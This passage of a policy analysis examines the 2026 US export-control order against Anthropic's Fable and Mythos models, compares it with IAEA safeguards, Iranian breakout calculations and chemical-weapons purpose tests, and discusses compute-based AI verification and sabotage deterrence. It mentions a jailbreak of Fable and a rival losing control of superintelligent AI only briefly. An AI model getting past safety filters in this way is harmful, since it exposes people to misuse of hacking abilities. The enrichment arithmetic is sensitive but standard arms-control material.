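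Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model. One filter had changed, and so had the company's relationship with the government. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). His statement and the complaints about Anthropic's recklessness suggest that officials were judging the company's conduct as well as the model's capability. The regulation that Lutnick cited contains neither kind of judgement.

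### A military-intelligence rule for everyone

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with foreign military intelligence. BIS introduced military-intelligence controls in January 2021 because the Act requires the president to control exports connected with foreign military-intelligence services.

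BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that an item is intended for a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and Iran. The end users are intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The end uses include developing, operating or repairing certain military items to support those organisations. BIS can also inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put or diverted to such a use.

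The power to inform companies lowers the standard of proof from knowledge to risk. Lutnick only had to judge the risk unacceptable. He did not have to show that Anthropic knew of a Russian spy using Fable, or even that such a spy existed. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave his judgement a factual basis.

The order's scope is harder to defend, because "specific exports" is an odd way to describe a requirement that covers every foreign person in every country, for any purpose. Mayer Brown called the requirement unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It isn't obvious that breaking into a power company's network would count as such a use, since the definition concerns work on military items.

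The government could answer that an order limited to the named countries would be easy to evade. A GRU officer can open an account through a front company in Canada, and the regulation does mention diversion. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, but its checks could have missed such an account. This argument would support stricter identity checks or a ban on customers with suspicious links, but it does less to explain why a Canadian researcher on Anthropic's staff needed a licence.

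The reported concern about a customer with links to China would fit section 744.22 much better than the jailbreak does. If that was the real reason, the order had a more conventional legal basis than its critics assumed, but its scope was even more disproportionate, because BIS could have told Anthropic to stop serving that one company.

Applying for the licence would probably not have helped either, because officials review applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

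### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have wanted to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer abroad uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees with direct access to them.

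Export controls could plausibly cover a model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could meet that definition. The user also clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted whole models, including their help with recipes and tax forms, and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

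The remaining question is whether access to Fable counts as an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" controlled technology or source code, or when somebody passes either on orally or in writing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June.

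Harvard Law Review considers a reply the government might make, that access may eventually transfer much of a model's capability because a rival can distil the model from its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers write software as source code, and computers run it as object code. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the definition of deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chat window one.

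This reasoning is persuasive about what the regulations mean, but it also shows how poorly they fit the danger. Export law protects the technology inside the product, while the government was worried about what people could do with the product. A foreign hacker who wants to break into a bank doesn't need Fable's weights, because an hour of unrestricted access would be enough.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt as widely distributed software, though that argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers receive no software.

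### The missing list entry for model weights

The government once had a capability rule for AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developers had published them. California and New York later used the same figure.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as gone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) describes entry 4E091, which covers model weights, as unenforced, and Mayer Brown refers to a policy of non-enforcement. BIS's published definitions still directed readers from "Model Weights" to that entry in August 2026. BIS seems to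 have abandoned the control without removing all of it from the regulations. Lutnick did not base his order on the control, which covered only weights and so would not have kept foreign customers from using Fable.

Other laws would not have been much easier to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Sanctions also normally target particular countries or people, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

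### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It argued that the order went beyond any law that could support it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers the major questions doctrine the company's most important argument. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. The doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

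Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on Legion's arguments, so the government can send another developer a similar letter without having a ruling against it. Such a ruling may be hard to get, as this case shows, because a developer that needs its product back within days will usually negotiate, and once it succeeds, its customers have little left to sue over.

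The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its supporters doubt BIS can already do so. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would fill only one of the gaps in the June order, because somebody would still have to decide which models to control.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on June 18 how he had made that decision. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same ability and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials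 identify an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed some of this at a hearing in July, where he testified that other departments had not conducted a review and that "is informed" letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer may be good for section 744.22, but it is weaker for the provision on emerging technologies, the other half of Lutnick's legal case.

### The case for the order and the case against it

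Defenders of the order point out that officials cannot take back a capability after it has spread. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the order as the cautious choice because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical merits to be judged later. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that CAISI does such assessments. A new regulation would have taken months to write, while the letter took effect within hours. Fable was back 19 days later with a stronger filter.

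These are good reasons for a short pause, but they weaken each day that the technical merits go unjudged or the judgement stays secret. CAISI already tests models for the leading developers, so it might have been able to check within days whether older models could reproduce Amazon's results. If it did, the government has not said what it found.

Hoefer explains why that comparison matters. A government can control a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do (the incremental test) or because it has a sensitive ability at all (the capability test). Anthropic's defence assumed the incremental test: if Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, blocking Fable denies an enemy nothing. Under the capability test, that argument would be irrelevant. Hoefer thinks the capability test is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and he expects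 agencies to drift towards it for that reason. He also takes seriously the worry that proof of a new danger may come too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so a government using the capability test would have to explain why it stopped only these two.

An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold, but the official attached no tests or scores to it. It is also hard to reconcile with the jailbreak, which by Anthropic's account had produced nothing beyond the reach of ordinary models. CAISI can measure abilities, but Hoefer finds no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

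Without such a standard, people looked for other motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Whatever the motive, Rasser objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary started the process, with no independent check or written public findings. Officials also had no options between leaving Fable alone and shutting it down. He proposes intermediate steps, such as requiring a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak and temporarily limiting access for more serious ones.

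Allies had a different complaint, which was that they had lost access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The control was meant to keep hacking tools from Chinese and Russian intelligence, but it also denied them to people defending European networks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calling the move "baffling" when the same government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China.

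Kessler's remarks suggest that the government sees the letter as a tool it may use again. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order. BIS would then be using an end-use rule about foreign spies to penalize developers for declining a voluntary capability review.

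BIS has a more orderly way to control a new technology. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish the technical parameters that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that have no entry yet. Developers could then check their own models against those parameters, as Nvidia checks its chips. They could also train models to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. BIS would first have to decide whether to measure the weights or the product, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. An entry that described the weights would treat a heavily filtered public product like an unfiltered hacking tool. If the entry described the product instead, a model's legal status could change whenever somebody found a new jailbreak.

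## Nuclear verification: materials, breakout time and undeclared aims

Nuclear inspectors work from published figures and do not have to decide what a government is planning. Anthropic had no published figure to check its models against when it received its order in June 2026.

Nuclear inspectors get their authority from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which most governments take to include enriching uranium for power stations. The same plants can enrich uranium for weapons, so a member can lawfully come very close to building one. Members without weapons must accept inspections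 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Accounting for material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. If a plant began the month with 500 kg of uranium, received 100 kg and shipped 80 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure only 515 kg, the 5 kg difference may be a measurement error, or somebody may have taken the material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks that inspectors should expect, such as dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection.

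Under the standard agreement, inspectors must detect the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of those last words, if an inspector finds 30 kg missing, the government has to explain where it went, and the inspector does not have to prove that the government wants a bomb.

Inspectors concentrate on losses of at least a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for waste in manufacturing. For uranium, the relevant isotope is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched. Inspectors also need to detect a loss in time, so the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

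| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in a pure compound, such as the gas used in centrifuges | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

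These times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute metals and finished the rest of the bomb. Few states would have done all that, but the assumption means inspectors don't have to guess how far any secret preparations have gone. The assumption also leads to frequent visits. PBS reports that, under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month.

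One exemption does depend on purpose. A state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine. It must first agree on an arrangement with the IAEA, and the exemption lasts only while the material is in that use. A developer that relies on the EU AI Act's research exemption needs no prior arrangement with the Commission.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

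Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and let inspectors into its declared sites. The inspectors could check that Iraq's declarations were correct, but this told them little about whether the declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme, partly in places they had never had reason to visit.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states can choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can take dust samples there, which may contain traces of undeclared enrichment. If a state has both agreements and inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the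 state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

The agency now plans inspections by working out every plausible route by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. A state might divert used fuel from a reactor, extract the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turn it into metal at a secret site. Inspectors then look for evidence of each step. According to the IAEA glossary, the analysis involves no "judgements about a State's intention to pursue any such path".

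The agency adjusts its inspections to each state using six factors, including the state's technical abilities, the timeliness of its reports and its cooperation with inspectors. A government that obstructs inspections can therefore expect different treatment from one that cooperates, even if their plants are identical. When the agency expanded this approach, Russia and some other states objected that it could allow political bias. The agency responded by limiting itself to a fixed list of factual matters, which does not include the government's motives.

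### A breakout calculation

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, without yet having built one. Analysts often measure it by breakout time. For uranium, this is the enrichment work needed to produce one significant quantity, divided by the work the available centrifuges can do in a year.

The unit is the separative work unit (SWU). If F kilograms of uranium go in, and P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste come out, the work is:

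SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Here p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, so a significant quantity is 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges. These were IR-1s, Iran's oldest model, which do roughly 0.9 SWU a year each, so together they could do about 4,550 SWU a year.

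| | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 60% enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 left in the waste | 0.3% | 20% |
| Feed needed | About 6,060 kg | About 49 kg |
| Work needed | About 5,360 SWU | About 62 SWU |
| Time with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | About 14 months | About 5 days |

On these assumptions, a state that has enriched uranium to 60% has done nearly 99% of the work of reaching 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of other isotopes for each atom of uranium-235, and the centrifuges have to remove almost all of them. At 60%, only two remain for every three atoms of uranium-235.

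The formula describes an ideal plant. A real one would lose time rearranging its pipes and starting up, and the result depends on the waste percentages chosen. The result also covers only the time needed to produce the material. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (July 2025) estimates that Iran would then need months to build a crude device, and a year or more to build a warhead for a ballistic missile.

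### Iran: close to a weapon, with no known decision to build one

The 2015 deal was largely an agreement about breakout time. American negotiators wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges, its enrichment level and its stock of uranium, and sent almost all its enriched uranium to Russia. It also accepted inspections that went far beyond the usual ones (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). Nobody had to settle whether Iran wanted a bomb. If it tried to make one, inspectors would probably notice, and other governments would have months to respond.

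President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to speed up its programme the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. By June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks.

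In March 2025, however, American intelligence agencies again assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered one. When Israel attacked on June 13, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a weapon within months or a year, but cited no evidence that it had decided to. The United States joined the attack eight days later and bombed the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow.

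The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for negotiated limits on weapons, concludes that Iran posed an urgent risk but not an imminent threat. Inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants regularly and would have detected a move to weapons-grade uranium. The case for striking is that evidence of a decision to build a bomb might have come too late to act on. The association accepts that work on the weapon itself, probably at hidden sites, would have been harder to detect and stop than enrichment.

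Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was also evidence about the country's aims, since power reactors generally use fuel enriched to less than 5%. The stock made an innocent explanation less likely, but it didn't show whether Iran wanted to make a bomb, keep the option open or have something to trade in negotiations.

### After the strikes

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Estimates of how far the strikes set Iran back ranged from months to years, partly because officials did not say what they were measuring. Rebuilding three large plants would take much longer than setting up a small hidden one with surviving centrifuges. The Arms Control Association thought Iran's breakout time could be only weeks if it had already equipped such a site and moved uranium there.

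Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. According to PBS, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the AP that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The calculation above gives nine because it assumes that some uranium-235 is left in the waste. In March 2026 Grossi said that a little over 200 kg was probably underground at Isfahan, but he was less specific about the rest. The containers are about the size of a scuba tank, and Iran had warned before the strikes that it would move its material if it was attacked. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) says that nobody can reliably count Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors had not monitored their production since 2021.

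The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. On March 18 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapon. TIME (2026) pointed out that her account appeared to contradict one of Trump's main reasons for the war. Even as an estimate of capability alone, two weeks was far shorter than the months Iran would have needed to make a bomb from its uranium.

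According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after February 28. A ceasefire began on April 8, and in June the US and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) reported that the interim ceasefire collapsed in July. The deadline for a final agreement passed on August 17.

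Inspectors have since returned to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, the only site they visited in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. Four Western governments jointly complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

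In late November, the United States was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock of enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* (2026). Iran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. In remarks published on December 6, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran had never left the negotiating table and was also ready for another war (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

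The strikes greatly reduced what Iran could enrich at its known plants, but they deprived other governments of their best information about what was left. In early 2025 Iran's breakout time was a matter of days, and inspectors regularly visited the plants where a breakout would probably have begun. By late 2026 it was probably longer, but nobody outside Iran could calculate it with confidence because the two main inputs, the uranium and the surviving centrifuges, were unknown. Intelligence agencies had to rely more on judging intent, which safeguards were supposed to make less important.

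### Whether latency protects a state

Iran's experience suggests that being close to having a nuclear bomb can be dangerous. Political scientists who have looked for a wider pattern disagree about what they found.

In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Fuhrmann and Tkach compiled a dataset of plants worldwide that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium from 1939 to 2012. Their initial analysis suggested that countries with such plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. An attacker might hold back because the victim could respond by building a bomb. But in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark found that latency offered little reliable protection, and they emphasised its potential costs, including pressure from other states.

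Such studies have trouble separating cause from effect, because a country with dangerous neighbours has more reason to want an enrichment plant and is also more likely to end up in a dispute. Rich countries with powerful allies, meanwhile, may have both advanced nuclear industries and fewer attackers. Military strikes on nuclear plants are also too rare for much statistical analysis. Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 show that the danger is real, but Japan has held a large stock of plutonium for decades without being bombed.

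Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) helps explain the mixed record. A state that wants concessions must convince other governments that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Its threat is not credible if it has very little nuclear technology, but if it has too much, other governments doubt its promise to stop because it could go back to building a bomb almost immediately. Latency is therefore most useful for bargaining at intermediate levels. In 2015, Iran could trade away most of its enriched uranium for sanctions relief. By 2025, its threat was stronger, but any promise of restraint would have needed much more verification to be convincing.

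### Chemical and biological weapons: bans based on purpose

Counting material works for nuclear weapons because few substances can fuel a bomb. Toxic chemicals are far more common, and some have both civilian and military uses. Factories use chlorine to make plastics and purify water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines chemical weapons partly by their intended use. Under its general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes".

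The condition about types and quantities makes intent easier to judge from outside. A swimming pool operator who orders a few drums of chlorine has an obvious reason. If the operator of a small pool orders enough for a city, inspectors can question the explanation without needing an admission of intent. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was suspicious for the same reason.

The convention also lists particularly dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants that make or use them, mostly in more than set amounts. The lists determine what companies report, and the general rule covers substances missing from them. A nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, two years before the family was added to the lists, but its purpose already made it an illegal weapon.

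The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, but it has no inspectorate to check the justification. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Even a stated purpose can be hard to assess. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this legal defensive research, while critics thought that building a weapon broke the treaty whatever the reason.

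A purpose test for AI would face the same difficulty, since a model trained to find security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The condition about types and quantities would help in only a few cases. It would give regulators reason to question a company that says it is building a customer-service assistant but trains it on large amounts of data about dangerous viruses. But a company could justify almost any data and any amount of computing by saying it is building a general-purpose model.

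### Counting chips and training runs

Proposals for international AI verification have mostly followed the nuclear model by focusing on things inspectors can count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national rules requiring companies to notify their government before a frontier training run, report large data centres and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would then check that countries were enforcing comparable rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. Governments would accept inspection in exchange for technology, as they do under the NPT.

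In some respects, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each type of dual-use item on the international nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they can use as much electricity as a city. Each chip could have a unique number in a registry, and auditors could make random checks that chips were still where their owners said.

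Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The inspectors would not see the company's data, which makes the method more acceptable to developers. But they would learn only that the chip was in use, and it might be answering customers' questions.

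Small accounting errors would matter, as they do with uranium. A data centre with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each working at 40% of its maximum speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform roughly 6 × 10^26 operations in a year. If its owner could not account for 3% of them, the missing operations would total about 1.9 × 10^25, almost twice the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. An inspector would therefore need very good records, or a way to confirm that the missing operations had not gone into a single large training run.

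Inspectors of AI developers could treat unexplained computing as nuclear inspectors treat uranium diverted "for purposes unknown", and require an explanation without first having to show that the developer was planning anything dangerous. This would work best if the agreement set in advance how much unexplained computing would trigger an inquiry.

The nuclear comparison is weaker once a model exists, because someone can copy its weights without any chips going missing. Training also doesn't use up chips, so last year's model could have been trained on chips that now have a harmless use. Chip accounting would still limit how many copies of a large model anyone could run. That matters if the danger comes from thousands of copies working together, but chip accounting would help much less if a single copy is dangerous.

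Better methods are just as serious a problem. The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb depends mainly on physics and the design, so the IAEA has been able to keep its 25 kg figure for decades. An AI agency's equivalent figure would keep falling as methods improved, which also makes a breakout calculation for AI much less certain than one for uranium. Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes computing will continue to drive progress, and that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Reasoning models and distillation have since made the possibility of significant algorithmic improvement harder to ignore.

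Inspectors also have the least access in the countries with the greatest nuclear capability. Nuclear Engineering International notes that in 2024 the agency's conclusions about the five recognised nuclear powers covered only selected facilities, under agreements those countries had offered voluntarily. An AI agency that followed this precedent would inspect the countries that were catching up and leave most American and Chinese data centres alone. That might slow the spread of frontier models but would do little about the models most likely to be dangerous first. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to work more like arms control, with each side inspecting the other.

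### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose relying less on trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of AI far more capable than people, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. A threatened state could spy on the project, sabotage it with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

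The threat would depend almost entirely on capability. A government that said it wanted advanced AI only for medicine would still look dangerous to its rivals if the same system could disable their defences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also support tracking advanced chips and keeping both chips and model weights away from terrorists and other hostile groups.

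Iran is a discouraging precedent for this kind of deterrence. Years of threats did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60%, and its scientists' knowledge and an unknown amount of nuclear material survived two military campaigns. Data centres would be easier to destroy than a plant inside a mountain, but a developer that feared an attack could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they had trained the model.

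Warning signs would also be harder to interpret for AI. Uranium enrichment can be measured as it rises from under 5% to 20%, 60% and 90%, and governments still disagreed about when Iran's progress justified an attack. AI developers have no accepted scale like this. A government that saw a sudden rise in a rival's computing power might have to guess whether the rival was seeking dominance or launching a popular product. Inspections could help it tell the difference, but a country that expects its data centres to be bombed has a strong reason not to reveal their locations to a potential attacker.

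## How well a developer's latent capability can be measured

An AI breakout estimate, like the one for uranium, divides the work still to be done by the work the equipment can do in a day. The main uncertainty is the amount of work, because nobody knows in advance how much computing a dangerous ability requires. The estimate is still useful because it separates the inputs inspectors could check from those they would have to guess.

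### How long a new model would take to build

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed. The company wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold in California and New York.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

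4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 3.456 × 10^24 operations a day

10^27 / (3.456 × 10^24) = about 289 days

If better methods cut the required computing to a third, the company could finish in about 96 days. All these inputs are illustrative, and outsiders could check some of them much more easily than others.

| Input | Value here | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second | Easy: the manufacturer publishes it |
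| Number of chips | 100,000 | Fairly easy from sales records and electricity use, but harder if the company rents chips |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40% | Hard without the developer's own logs |
| Computing the ability requires | 10^27 FLOP | Nobody knows until someone has built a similar model |
| Saving from better methods | Two-thirds | Hard: developers keep their methods secret |

A developer's physical inputs are easier to measure than its other inputs because regulators can track chips and energy, as Caputo points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

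Modest errors multiply in an estimate of how long a developer would need to train a model. Suppose an inspector knows only that the company has between 80,000 and 120,000 chips, that they run at between 30% and 50% of their top speed, and that the model needs between a third of 10^27 FLOP and the full amount, depending on the developer's methods. Training could then take anywhere from about 64 to 482 days. Uncertainty about methods contributes more to that range than the other two unknowns combined, so an exact chip count would help only a little.

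The calculation also assumes that the company uses every chip for this one run. If it keeps half of them to serve customers, the run takes twice as long. Gathering data, post-training and restarting after failures also add time. But the company could shorten the run by renting more chips, or avoid a run of this size by distilling a rival's model. A regulator could reasonably use the estimate to decide which companies to question first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a minister that a company is 96 days from a dangerous model.

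### How well computing predicts ability

Until about 2024, developers could forecast the results of a training run fairly well. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its developer adds computing power and data. According to Caputo, those errors correlate reasonably well with performance on many economically valuable tasks. The relationship was never exact, and models sometimes gained abilities that nobody had forecast. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, which is only indirect evidence of whether it can do something specific, such as hack into a bank.

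By early 2025, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text, while leading models were already training on around 15 trillion. Models kept improving anyway, partly because developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

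That method uses inference compute, the computing a model does each time someone runs it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that pre-training now explains less of overall progress than it did, and that extra inference compute can partly make up for a smaller training run. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers had it repeatedly combine its own draft answers. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens.

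These are selected successes on particular benchmarks, so they don't give a margin of error for compute as a measure of ability. Goemans and colleagues say the substitution works only "within limits" and accept that the quality of the base model still matters. Training compute therefore remains a sensible way to choose which models to test, but is much less useful for ranking them by how dangerous they are.

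Inference compute also makes it harder to say how soon open-weight models catch up with the frontier. By late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the leading closed models, but no single figure fits every task, because the gap depends on how much compute each model may use. With equal compute budgets, the weaker model may look half a year behind. An attacker who pays for two or three times as many tokens may close that gap on the task they care about. Regulators can therefore also treat a dangerous result from a closed model as an early warning that anyone may soon be able to download a model with the same capability.

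### Passing a test and failing one

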